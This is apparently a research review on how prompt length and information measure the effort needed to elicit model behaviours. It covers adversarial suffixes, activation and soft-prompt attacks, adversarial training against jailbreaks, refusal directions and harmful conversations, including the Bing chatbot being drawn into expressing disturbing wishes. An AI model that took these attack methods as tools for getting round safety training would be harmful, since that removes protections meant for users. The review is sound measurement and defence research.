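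One reason may be that the target is only a single output token. There are as many one-token prompts as possible next tokens, so the counting argument, which shows that most long outputs have no short prompt, doesn't rule out a one-token prompt for any next token. The prompt length needed then depends on which output the model gives for each prompt. Eliciting a single token is also much less than eliciting a behaviour, since making a model start its answer with "Roses" does not make the rest of the answer rhyme.

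The share of failures fell roughly exponentially as the researchers allowed longer prompts, so each extra token removed about the same proportion of the remaining failures. They do not know whether this holds beyond ten tokens. They also warn against directly comparing Llama and Falcon, whose vocabularies have about 30,000 and 65,536 tokens.

### Proving that an output is out of reach

A search can't establish a minimum prompt length, but Bhargava and colleagues prove a theorem that gives one for self-attention, the part of a transformer in which tokens exchange information. A self-attention layer represents each token as a vector and computes a weighted average of vectors derived from all the tokens. Adding k vectors of limited size can shift that average only by a limited amount.

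For each token i of the original text, the theorem takes the layer's output without any added vectors and measures the part perpendicular to the desired output. No k added vectors can produce the desired output if, for any i,

size of the perpendicular part > k γ_i, where γ_i = e^α σ_v M_u / g_i

M_u is the largest allowed size of an added vector, and σ_v is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector before averaging. The number g_i is the total weight that token i gives to the original text, and e^α is the most weight it can give to one added vector. For example, if the perpendicular part were size 12 and γ_i were 2.5, at least five added vectors would be needed, because 12 / 2.5 = 4.8.

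This is a true lower bound, and it behaves much like a distance because outputs that are further away need more input. But the theorem covers only one layer, and nobody has extended it to a whole model, which has many layers with other operations between them. The factor e^α can also be so large that the theorem rules out almost nothing. The searches give upper bounds for complete models, so the two methods don't yet bound the same number from below and above.

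### Short prompts as a test of memorisation

An upper limit is good enough when the aim is to show that a short prompt exists. Schwarzschild and colleagues use it to test whether a model has memorised a text. Their adversarial compression ratio is

ratio = number of tokens in the text / number of tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model output it exactly

They count a text as memorised if the ratio is above one, because a prompt shorter than the text can't contain all of it, so the model must supply the rest. The search may miss the shortest prompt, which would make the measured ratio too low but never too high, so only a ratio above one is reliable.

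They checked the measure on Pythia models, whose training text is public. Larger models had memorised more of a set of famous quotations, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters had memorised almost half of them. It had also memorised some Wikipedia sentences from its training text, typically stock phrases that appear many times on the internet. The program never found a prompt shorter than the text itself for sentences from news articles published after the models were trained, or for random strings of 3 to 17 tokens.

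The random strings are a weak check. By the counting argument, shorter prompts can reach at most about 1 in 50,000 strings of a given length in a model with Pythia's vocabulary, so none of 100 random strings would be expected to pass, however good or bad the test was. The news sentences are more informative because they are ordinary English, much of which a model can predict. If general fluency were enough to compress a text, some of them should have passed.

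The researchers also repeated the experiment with a simpler search method. It found slightly longer prompts, but the four kinds of text ranked in the same order. This makes it less likely that the ranking is an accident of one search method, although both methods could share a weakness.

A high ratio doesn't always mean memorisation. A model asked to count from 1 to 1,000 will produce thousands of tokens from a prompt of only a few, because it can follow the rule. Schwarzschild and colleagues set such cases aside because they are mainly interested in copyright in creative works. Anyone who applied the ratio to behaviours would face the same difficulty, because most behaviours are more like counting than reciting a quotation.

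### Fort's scaling law

The length in tokens of a soft prompt, or of another input made of vectors, indicates little about how much control the experimenter has. Fort (2023) measured this control directly in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*. A model first converts each input token into a vector, called its activations. Fort let a program alter the vectors of the first a tokens and tested how long a string of random tokens it could then make the model output exactly.

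Short strings were nearly always possible and long ones nearly never. Fort took the length at which half the attempts succeeded, t_max, and found that it grew in proportion to the number of altered vectors:

t_max = κ a

The constant κ is the number of output tokens that one vector controls. Fort estimated κ for Pythia-1.4B at 119 and 128, from two overlapping sets of experiments. t_max was proportional to the fraction of each vector's coordinates that was altered. Requiring one alteration to work for several different texts and targets at once also reduced t_max, in proportion to their number.

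The scaling law can be restated in bits:

χ κ log₂ V = d p

Here d is the number of coordinates in each vector and p is the number of bits that store each coordinate, so each vector has d p bits. V is the vocabulary size, so specifying one output token takes log₂ V bits. χ is the number of input bits needed to control one output bit.

The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, has d = 512, p = 16 and V = 50,304. One vector therefore has 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits. Fort measured κ = 24.2, and each output token takes log₂ V = 15.62 bits, so one vector controlled 24.2 × 15.62 = 378 bits of output. Dividing 8,192 by 378 gives χ = 21.7.

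Across five Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, χ ranged from 15 to 25. Fort considers this remarkably constant and takes it as evidence that control depends mainly on the sizes of the input and output spaces. That is fair for Pythia, but training evidently matters too, since χ is 49 for Phi-1 and 27 for Phi-1.5, even though the two models have the same parameter count, d and vocabulary.

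The values of χ also depend on how many bits are counted per coordinate. Fort counts all 16 but suspects that the models do not use them all. If they used only eight, every χ would be half as large.

### Tokens against vectors

Fort then tried replacing whole tokens in the input to the 70-million-parameter model, changing only the start of a random 40-token text. A 50 per cent success rate required replacing 11.7 tokens to force one chosen output token, 16.7 to force two and 33.4 to force four. Fort summarises this as κ = 0.12, or about eight input tokens for each output token. The result for a single output token is close to Bhargava and colleagues' finding that ten tokens were enough for 46 per cent of uniformly sampled targets in a model 100 times larger.

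Input and output tokens carry the same number of bits, so χ for tokens is simply 1 / 0.12, or 8.3. The comparison looks like this:

| Input that the program changes | Output tokens controlled per input position | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 0.12 | 8.3 |
| Vectors | 24.2 | 21.7 |

Vectors are about 200 times as powerful as tokens per position, but tokens are 2.6 times as efficient per bit. Fort suggests that the model makes better use of tokens because it was trained on them, whereas most altered vectors are unlike the inputs it was trained on. This reversal is a strong argument for expressing counts in bits when the inputs are of different kinds.

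The factor of 2.6 is uncertain because both values of χ are upper limits. The token search chose each token in turn without revising it later, and the vector search stopped after 300 steps. Better searches would probably lower both values, but nobody knows which would fall further.

κ also depends somewhat on how far the altered vectors are from the output. It stayed about the same with up to 100 unaltered tokens in between, then fell steadily with the logarithm of the distance. At 2,000 tokens, it was about 8, a third of its original value.

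### Soft prompts and performance on tasks

Fort chose arbitrary strings as targets. Soft prompts are more often trained to make a model perform a task, so the vectors have to work on questions outside the training set. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trained soft prompts of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors for Google's T5 family of models without changing the models themselves. They tested the prompts on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks.

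Most model sizes needed more than one vector for good results. Increasing the number to 20 usually helped a great deal, and going beyond 20 helped only slightly. The largest model, with 11 billion parameters, did well with a single vector. Lester and colleagues suggest that larger models need less input to reach a target behaviour.

Part of that trend may come from counting vectors, since vectors in larger models have more coordinates. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods, the T5-large model stops improving at 20 vectors, or about 20,000 trained numbers. The 11-billion-parameter model does equally well with 5 or 150 vectors, and five of its vectors also contain about 20,000 numbers. The fourfold difference between 20 and 5 vectors therefore disappears if we count trained numbers instead. The largest model may still need fewer,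 since it did well with one vector, but the difference is smaller in trained numbers than in vectors.

The best length also depends on the task. *XPrompt* (2022) likewise found little gain beyond 20 vectors on a T5 model. But *P-Tuning v2* (2021) reports that a short soft prompt is usually enough for simple comprehension tasks, while hard sequence-labelling tasks usually benefit from more than 100 vectors. We would expect harder tasks to need longer prompts if length measured distance.

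However, the same paper found that the best length could depend on the training method. On three datasets, with the task and model held fixed, performance peaked at a shorter length when a small network generated the vectors than when the vectors were trained directly.

Lester and colleagues found similar effects. In the smaller models, results depended heavily on whether the vectors started as random numbers or as copies of real tokens' vectors. The larger models performed slightly worse with more than 100 vectors. A longer soft prompt should be able to do nearly everything a shorter one can, so the decline is probably due to the difficulty of training it.

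The original T5 models had learned only to fill in gaps in text, and on many tasks the researchers could not train a soft prompt that made the mid-sized ones give a valid answer. These models scored zero, while the smallest model did better. The failure was especially misleading because three repeated runs gave similar results, which made it look dependable. The models did well after some further training on ordinary text, which suggests that the unfamiliar format had been a large part of the problem.

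### How much text one vector can hold

The number of vectors would be a more useful measure if we knew how much information each could supply. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* by training a separate vector for each text, with the model unchanged, until the vector made the model reproduce the text.

One vector was enough for Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce 1,568 tokens of a book, for Llama-3.2-1B to reproduce 512 and for Pythia-160M to reproduce 80. A text counted as reproduced if the model predicted more than 99 per cent of its tokens correctly, so a 1,568-token text could include up to 15 mistakes. The model saw the correct preceding text for each prediction. If it had generated the text freely, an early mistake might have caused later ones.

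A model can guess many words of ordinary English without the vector, so Kuratov and colleagues measured how much the vector itself lowered the text's NLL. This is the prompt value from Pass's formula, with a vector as the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the reduction averaged 4,866 bits for old books, 4,769 for fan fiction published after October 2024 (which the model could not have seen in training), and 4,541 for random words. These differences are smaller than the variation between texts of the same kind.

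One vector could store at most 792 tokens of random words, about half the figure for books, but the reduction in NLL was nearly the same. Each model thus has a roughly fixed capacity per vector, measured in bits of NLL. A vector can reproduce a text whose NLL is below that capacity, and it lowers the NLL of a text above it by about that capacity. The older Pythia models are a partial exception, since their vectors reduced NLL more for random words than for books.

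Capacity also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, compared with the 8,192 that strict proportionality would give.

In this case, the length of an optimised input does behave like a distance. The number of vectors needed is approximately the text's NLL divided by the capacity of one vector. Bhargava and colleagues found no such relation, but their targets were single tokens, whose NLLs differ by a few dozen bits at most. Kuratov and colleagues' targets ran to thousands of bits, so irregularities in any one search were too small to obscure the relation.

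Their results can also be checked against Fort's, because both studies used Pythia models. The table shows how many tokens of random material one vector could produce:

| Model | Random tokens (Fort's κ) | Random words, in tokens (longest reproduced) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 36 | 65 |
| Pythia-410M | 70 | 72 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 119 to 128 | 139 |

The two studies' results agree well for the two larger models, considering that the studies used different targets, searches and standards of success. Both studies also found that a vector controlled fewer tokens in Pythia-2.8B than in Pythia-1.4B, although the larger model's vectors have more coordinates.

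Capacity depends on the model as well as on the size of its vectors. Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B both have vectors of 2,048 coordinates, or 32,768 bits, but one vector could store 316 tokens of random words in the Llama model and 139 in the Pythia model. Kuratov and colleagues attribute such gaps to the quality of pretraining. A behaviour could therefore need fewer vectors in a newer model simply because each vector can store more in that model.

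These capacities make the number of vectors a poor measure for most behaviours. Raising the rate of rhyming from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 takes about nine or ten bits, whereas one vector in Llama-3.2-1B can reduce NLL by over 2,000 bits. If only information mattered, one vector would be enough for almost any behaviour. The smaller T5 models needed more than one, so something other than storage must have limited them. Perhaps it is harder to find a vector that works on thousands of unseen questions than one that reproduces a single text.

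The random words also show that success with a soft prompt is weak evidence about what the model already contained. No model had learned that sequence of 792 tokens in training, so the vector must have supplied it. Schwarzschild and colleagues' test limits how much the prompt can supply by requiring it to have fewer tokens than the output. A test that used soft prompts would need a similar limit in bits.

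### Training against short suffixes

Adversarial training can raise the number of suffix tokens needed to jailbreak a model. A program searches for suffixes that work against the model, and developers then train the model to refuse requests that contain them. Searching for long suffixes takes a lot of memory and time, so Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) asked in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* whether training on short ones is enough.

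Fu and colleagues began with a simplified model that has a single attention layer and predicts a number from worked examples in its prompt. An attacker adds M further examples and may shift each one by a limited amount to make the prediction as wrong as possible. In earlier work they cite, attackers could shift an example by any amount, and one example was always enough. A count of examples or tokens is therefore informative only if each one has a limited effect.

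For a model trained against M_train altered examples and tested against M_test, they prove an upper bound on the error that depends on

√M_test / M_train

This ratio stays the same if the length of the training suffixes grows with the square root of the attack length. For example, if attacks become four times as long, a developer has to make the training suffixes only twice as long.

They then trained five open language models against suffixes of various lengths and attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. The attacks' success rate rose with the ratio, as the theory suggests. Training against 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate by at least 30 per cent in every experiment, even when the attack suffixes were six times as long.

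The theorem concerns a much simpler system than a language model, and its bound leaves out constant factors, so most of the evidence comes from the experiments. These measure what a particular search achieves within its budget. The training may have eliminated most of the suffixes that used to work, or it may have left many of them but made them harder to find. Either would lower the success rate and raise the length of the shortest suffix found, but only the first would mean that the behaviour had moved further from the model's default.

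## Written steering prompts, short programs and what training changed

The instruction "Answer every question in rhyming couplets" can replace what might otherwise be a long series of rhyming examples. It can be short because the model can already rhyme and only has to be told to do so. If a behaviour depends on knowledge the model lacks, the prompt has to supply that knowledge and may need to be thousands of times longer.

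### Naming a behaviour

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested how well two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 translated French into English. They scored the translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. With the larger version, a prompt with ten examples in OpenAI's format scored 27.9, while a prompt with no examples scored 33.3. The prompt with no examples contained only the French sentence and the names of the two languages, each name followed by a colon. Adding ten examples to this prompt raised its score by only 0.1. Adding one example lowered it to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story.

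They conclude that examples of this kind mostly help the model locate a task it has already learned. Ten sentence pairs could hardly teach French, so the vocabulary and grammar must come from training. But they tested only one language pair, and naming the task did not always give the better score. The smaller version did slightly better with ten examples in OpenAI's format than with the bare colon prompt, and OpenAI had reported 38.3 for the larger version with 64 examples. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) describes a similar pattern across tasks, in which a description alone is sometimes nearly as good as a few examples and the two together are often better.

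If demonstrations are evidence about which kind of conversation the model is continuing, an instruction is much stronger evidence. Suppose an instruction to rhyme comes before 1 in 10 of the rhyming conversations in the training text, but only 1 in 100,000 of the prose ones. The instruction then multiplies the odds of rhyme by 10,000, which adds 13.3 bits to the log-odds. That is the same effect as about 27 demonstrations if each adds half a bit, or about 266 if each adds a twentieth of a bit.

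*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) builds a theory on this idea, in which a hidden task generates both the demonstrations and the instruction, and one task can have many valid instructions. In this theory, repeating an instruction word for word lengthens the prompt without adding evidence about the task, whereas a new wording may add some. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested this on a model built to choose between addition and subtraction, separately varying the number of instructions in the prompt and the number of distinct wordings among them. The two had clearly different effects, which the paper takes as support for counting repeated copies as one piece of evidence.

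Naming one of a million equally likely tasks takes about 20 bits, however complicated the task is. "Translate this into French" has as many words as "Write this in capitals", although translation requires far more knowledge. Once the prompt has identified the task, making it longer has little effect on the model's behaviour.

### Supplying what the model lacks

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested models on Kalamang, a recently documented language that was absent from the models' training text. Simply asking for a translation into Kalamang produces very little that is correct, so they added various parts of a grammar book and other material to the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model with a million-token context window. They scored the translations by character and word overlap with a correct translation, on a scale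 that is not comparable with BLEU. The tokens here are roughly words.

| Material in the prompt | Tokens | Score, English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 |
| Selected sentence pairs from the book | 800 | 38.9 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 |
| All the book's sentence pairs | 15,600 | 26.6 |
| Those pairs, the word list and 400 more pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 |
| The book's explanations without its examples | 81,300 | 22.6 |
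| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 |
| The whole book, the word list and 400 more pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 |

No short instruction could have replaced this material, because the model had no knowledge of Kalamang to draw on. But length alone is a poor guide to how much useful information a prompt supplies. The 81,300 tokens of grammatical explanation did much worse than 800 tokens of selected examples, which also beat the complete set they came from. In the other translation direction, the selected and complete sets scored about the same.

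A prompt must contain more relevant information to cover more cases. A word list that covers twice as many words takes about twice as many tokens, and rephrasing can't avoid this if the words are unpredictable. A prompt for one sentence can be short because it needs only the few words in that sentence, but a prompt that must work for any sentence needs most of the vocabulary.

A large threshold count can therefore mean that the model lacks some knowledge, or that it has the knowledge but training has made it less likely to use it. A chat model refuses a plain request for a forbidden behaviour even when the request is clear. The long prompts in many-shot experiments mostly serve to overcome that refusal.

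### Prompts valued in training examples

Another way to measure the value of a written prompt is to count the training examples it saves. In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) on several classification tasks in two ways. One way was to add a new output layer that learned to pick a class. The other was to write each item as text with a missing word and train the model to fill it in. For example, the model might see a passage and a question followed by a gap, which it learned to fill with "Yes" or "No".

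They trained both versions on different amounts of data, from ten examples to the full dataset, and plotted accuracy against the number of examples. If the prompted version reaches 70 per cent with 100 examples and the other version needs 400, the prompt is worth 300 examples at that accuracy. They averaged this gap over the range of accuracies that both versions reached.

A control prompt used random first names in place of the answer words, so the model had to learn from the training data which name stood for which answer. The table gives the value of the normal prompt compared first with the new output layer and then with the control prompt.

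| Task | Examples saved compared with a new output layer | Examples saved compared with random names |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 3,506 ± 536 | 150 ± 252 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 752 ± 46 | 299 ± 81 |
| RTE (similar to MNLI) | 282 ± 34 | 404 ± 68 |
| CB (similar to MNLI, with very little data) | 90 ± 2 | 78 ± 2 |
| WiC (does a word have the same sense twice?) | −424 ± 74 | −354 ± 166 |

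On MNLI, the prompt kept nearly all of its 3,500-example advantage when the answer words were meaningless, so the words "Yes" and "No" contributed little. Most of the advantage must have come from presenting the task as ordinary text. On CB, most of the benefit came from the meaning of the answer words. On WiC, the prompt made performance worse. An MNLI prompt lets the model use what it already learned, and clearly does not contain the information in 3,500 examples.

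In *How Many Data Samples is an Additional Instruction Worth?*, Puri, Mishra and colleagues (2022) measured the value of extra wordings of an instruction in the same way. They fine-tuned BART-base, another small model, with several wordings of each task's instruction, then worked out how many more examples it would need to do equally well with only one wording. Each extra wording was worth about 200 examples on average, but the figure ranged from 58 to 460 depending on how much data they started with and whether they trained on one task or many.

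Both studies count fine-tuning examples, which change a model's weights, so their figures can't be converted into a number of shots. Nguyen and colleagues' more recent comparison of descriptions with demonstrations is closer to a threshold count, because it puts the descriptions and the demonstrations in the prompt.

### The length and complexity of a conversation

A user can also steer a model over several turns, and the model's own replies may help steer it. Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, therefore define conversational length as the total length of the user's messages alone. The minimum conversational length for an output is the smallest total among all conversations that lead the model to that output.

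Conversational complexity replaces the length of each user message with its Kolmogorov complexity, given the conversation so far and with the user as the reference machine. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, so the estimate is the total surprisal of the user's messages under a language model, each given everything before it.

Suppose a user asks "What is the capital of France?", gets the answer, and then asks "What is its population?" The two questions have 53 characters, or 424 bits at eight bits per character. Their complexity is lower, partly because the model's answer about Paris makes the second question easier to guess. The minimum conversational complexity of an output is the lowest complexity of any conversation that produces it.

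Burden and colleagues illustrate the difference with three invented conversations that reach the same harmful output: a long fictional story, a short string of cipher-like characters and a simple two-step exchange. The story is 2,224 bits long, the cipher-like string 128 and the exchange 504. Their complexities under LLaMA-2 7B, the study's reference model, are 352, 134 and 115 bits respectively. The cipher-like string is by far the easiest route when measured by length, but few people would think of typing it. Burden and colleagues regard the two-step exchange, which is the easiest by complexity, as the most worrying case.

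Their case study is a conversation from February 2023 in which Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to express disturbing wishes. They estimated the complexity of each of his messages, with up to 2,000 tokens of earlier conversation as context. The early messages were mostly simple. Complexity jumped when Roose introduced the idea of a hidden "shadow self" and asked the chatbot to imagine acting on it, then stayed fairly high, with dips when he changed the subject. Some of the jumps may reflect longer messages, because the estimate is a sum over all the tokens in a message and Roose's later questions included long hypothetical ones. One conversation also can't establish the minimum complexity needed to get the same response.

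For a broader test, they used about 40,000 conversations in which people had tried to make Anthropic's models produce harmful output. They compared the 20 per cent of conversations rated most harmful with the 20 per cent rated least harmful. The harmful ones tended to be longer and more complex, though the two groups overlapped a lot. In a sample of 5,000, length and complexity had a correlation of 0.949, so length accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in complexity. In this dataset, the complexity measure therefore adds little information beyond a character count.

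For the model without safety training, a classifier given only the two measures would rank a harmful conversation above a harmless one about 82 per cent of the time. The figure was 74 per cent for a model trained to behave as if it had a standing instruction (context distillation), 62 per cent for one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and 46 per cent, no better than chance, for one whose worst responses were filtered out (rejection sampling).

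The lowest complexities among the harmful conversations come closest to a threshold count:

| Model | Harmful conversations | Lowest complexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 1,401 | 43.7 |
| Context distillation | 6,211 | 52.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 158 | 56.8 |
| Rejection sampling | 22 | 73.5 |

The minimum rises with the amount of protection. Sample size may account for part of this, because smaller samples tend to have higher minima and the two highest minima come from the two smallest samples. It can't explain the increase from 43.7 to 52.5 bits, because the second sample is larger. The conversations also led to different kinds of harmful output, so the table does not compare a single behaviour across models.

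Burden and colleagues turn complexity into a measure of risk by multiplying the harm of each conversation by 2^(−complexity) and summing the results. A 30-bit difference in complexity therefore changes the weight given to a conversation's harm about a billionfold. This assumes that people type messages about as often as the reference model predicts. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that someone determined to get around a model's safeguards may deliberately write something complex, in which case the formula could badly underestimate the risk.

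### Prompts, data and weight changes as programs

A prompt is only one way to adapt a model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* puts prompts on the same scale as training by treating each as part of a computer program. The hypothesis in the title is that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining, and that later training mostly brings this knowledge to the surface. The paper makes it measurable with the definition

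C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model's weights θ

Using the model doesn't increase the program's length, so the length covers only what one must add. The researchers write their programs in Python and don't count standard libraries. They also don't count the work of finding a program, which may involve a great deal of training.

To turn a prompt into a program, the researchers compress it using the model's own predictions, so that its size in bits is its negative log-likelihood, and store the result with a short script. The script unpacks the prompt and puts it in front of every question. For training data, they compress a set of examples in the same way, and the script unpacks them and fine-tunes the model on them before answering. For a weight change, they train a small set of additional parameters, called an adapter, and store its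 values directly, normally at 16 bits each.

The three tasks were GSM8K's arithmetic problems, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a computer can check, such as using only lower-case letters. The models were SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Olmo3 (7 billion and 32 billion), all before post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

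Some of the programs were only about half a kilobyte long. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the arithmetic problems, but a program of 4,358 bits raised the largest model's score to 72.2 per cent. A program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter model's translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU. The Python script takes up at least 2,800 of those bits, which leaves fewer than 1,200 for anything specific to translation.

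Raising the largest model's arithmetic score further, from 72.2 to 78.4 per cent, required a program of about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as long. Prompts generally gave the best results for very short programs, training data for medium ones and adapters for long ones. A complexity figure is therefore incomplete without its target score, just as a threshold count is incomplete without its required rate.

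### Before and after post-training

The researchers compared versions of SmolLM3 and the smaller Olmo3 from different stages of training, on arithmetic and instruction following. With random weights, before any training, Olmo3 never got above 1.1 per cent on arithmetic, however long the program. After pretraining it could reach 67.6 per cent, but needed a program of about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes). Its best score on instruction following took 25 million bits (3 megabytes). SmolLM3's arithmetic score kept improving up to 50 billion bits (about 6 gigabytes).

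After post-training, making programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly changed scores, and the best scores were higher than before. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent on arithmetic and from 49.6 to 70.5 per cent on instruction following. The paper describes the program length needed as falling from megabytes or gigabytes to less than a kilobyte, although 10,000 bits is 1.25 kilobytes.

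All these sizes are upper limits, and the ones in gigabytes are probably far above the minimum. Storing SmolLM3's 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes 48 billion bits, so a 50-billion-bit program is about large enough to replace the whole model. The paper gives the size of its largest training set as only 30 million bits. A program that stored those examples and repeated the training should produce the same weights, and it would be more than a thousand times shorter. For Olmo3, the drop on arithmetic from 5 million bits to 10,000 is smaller but more believable.

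Post-training had also included material for both tests, as the paper points out. So part of the drop may come from direct practice on these tasks.

### What a change in the count implies

The appeal of such results is that they seem to measure how much information training put into a behaviour. If the model needed 5 million bits of help before training and needs 10,000 afterwards, training would appear to have supplied the difference. For true program lengths, there is a good argument for this. Someone with the old model could write a program that first applies the weight change made by training and then runs the 10,000-bit program. That would be a valid program for the old model, so it can't be shorter than the shortest one, 5 million bits. The description of the weight change must therefore take up nearly all of the 5 million. In general,

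information in the weight change ≥ C(T_δ | old weights) − C(T_δ | new weights) − a small constant

The paper proves the corresponding result for comparing having a model with having none, and the same argument applies to two versions of one model. There is also an upper limit, because the weight change can't contain more information than the training data and training procedure together. Measuring the size of the change can give a far higher figure. Even at one bit per parameter, SmolLM3's change would take 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of the largest training set in the experiments.

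In practice, researchers know only upper limits on both program lengths, and the difference between two upper limits does not limit the true difference. If an undiscovered program of 20,000 bits would elicit the behaviour from the old model, the true drop is at most 20,000 bits.

A further problem with threshold counts is that a prompt can't apply a weight change. A developer could modify a model so that it rhymes only after 10,000 demonstrations. That rule might take only a hundred bits or so to describe, yet it could raise the threshold count from 20 to 10,000. So the inequality doesn't carry over from programs to prompts. Measured counts do change with training, and a higher count shows that training changed something relevant to the behaviour, but the size of the change may have little to do with how much information was added.

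Refusal is the clearest real example of how this could happen. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that changing a model's internal activity along one direction could turn refusal on or off. In a model whose internal state has 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each, storing a direction takes at most 65,536 bits, or 8 kilobytes, and specifying a shift along it takes one more number. If safety training mostly made such a shift, it would raise the counts for hundreds of forbidden behaviours at once. Adding up those increases would count the same small change hundreds of times.

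Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including unsafe requests, questions with missing information and tasks the model can't do. The typical similarity between two directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But pushing a model along any of them increased its refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, in nearly the same proportions for each direction. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for instance by citing a policy or asking for clarification.

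Removing the direction for unsafe requests had a more selective effect. It largely eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the model still refused about 30 to 50 per cent of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues also broke the model's internal state down into simpler features and found a core set shared by many kinds of refusal, plus others specific to one kind. Refusal training therefore seems to have changed both a shared mechanism for refusing and many separate details.

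Measuring behaviours together best answers the objection about shared changes. Suppose that restoring each of two behaviours separately takes a 1,000-bit program, and restoring both takes 1,050 bits. The behaviours then have about 950 bits in common, and adding the separate figures would overstate the total as 2,000. The task-complexity experiments measured each task separately, so their figures can't be added up, though each can still serve as an estimate for its own task.

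Another objection is that a count measures what one has to tell the model, not what its weights store. Naming two languages is enough to get a translation from either a fluent model or a mediocre one, although the fluent model must store much more about French. Similarly, the 10,000 bits for arithmetic after post-training do not measure the size of the model's arithmetic skill. A count can even rise while the stored knowledge stays the same. Arora and colleagues' fits suggest this happens when tuning lowers the prior probability of a behaviour. *Minionese* (2026) describes related evidence from 2025 that a model can still internally represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing.

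One can reply that the inference relies on the difference between two counts, not on either count alone. If the new model needs less help to reach the same score, the help it no longer needs from the prompt must now come from its weights. For Kalamang, for example, Aycock and colleagues trained a small translation model on the grammar book's sentence pairs, and it came within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book in its prompt. Similar material was useful whether it was in the prompt or learned in training.

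This reply works best when the prompt has to supply knowledge. If naming the task is enough both before and after training, the count hardly changes, however much the model has learned. Raising the required score can help, because a mediocre model may need a dictionary in the prompt to reach a translation score that a fluent model reaches given only the names of the two languages. The comparison then shows only what training added towards reaching that score.

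## What makes a count misleading, and how to measure one

Comparing counts before and after training, or between two models, is fair only if the experimenter obtained them in the same way, because choices unrelated to the model can change a count severalfold.

### The required success rate

In a hypothetical experiment, a model rhymes in 3 per cent of its answers after 8 demonstrations, 20 per cent after 32, 70 per cent after 128 and 90 per cent after 256. The experimenter wants the threshold counts for rates of 10, 50 and 80 per cent, but none of the tested counts produced those rates. The table shows three ways to estimate them.

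| Required rate | Smallest tested count that reaches it | Straight line between rates | Straight line between log-odds, with shots on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 | 18 | 19 |
| 50% | 128 | 90 | 76 |
| 80% | 256 | 192 | 169 |

The log-odds are −2 bits at 32 shots and +1.22 bits at 128, so they reach zero 62 per cent of the way between the two. Going from 32 to 128 takes two doublings, and 62 per cent of two is 1.24. The count is therefore 32 × 2^1.24, or about 76.

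In the last column, the choice of rate changes the count ninefold. The choice of method changes it less, though taking the smallest tested count that reaches the rate always rounds up and can nearly double the result.

Requiring the behaviour to appear at a high rate means using long prompts, which can affect a model in other ways, while a low required rate takes many trials to measure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that telling a 1 per cent rate from a 0.5 per cent rate takes about 3,700 prompts per model, and that a test of this size would still miss the difference one time in five.

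Chance also tends to make the first passing count too low. If the true rate at a given count is 40 per cent and the experimenter collects 20 answers, there is about a 24 per cent chance that at least half will rhyme. With three such counts, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one will seem to reach one half.

### Shots and tokens as units

Shots vary in length, and *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack's success depended more on the total length of the prompt than on the number of shots. Over some ranges, success fell as the prompt got longer.

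Shots of the same length can also differ in how much they help. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (2025) tested several models with a single example and found that performance could be significantly better or worse than with none, depending on the example. With many shots these differences partly average out, and researchers tend to reuse one random set of examples for every question, according to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025). A count from one set doesn't show how much the result would change with another.

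Counting tokens accounts for differences in length, but models split text into tokens differently. If a persona description is 250 tokens in one model and 320 in another, the second model appears to need 28 per cent more input when both need the same description. For written text, the experimenter can avoid this by also reporting words or characters. That does not work for an adversarial suffix, because the search for each model builds the suffix from that model's own vocabulary.

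### The number of attempts

If a model gives the target response 1 per cent of the time, the chance that it will do so at least once in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. A success rate therefore means little unless the experimenter states how many tries each question got.

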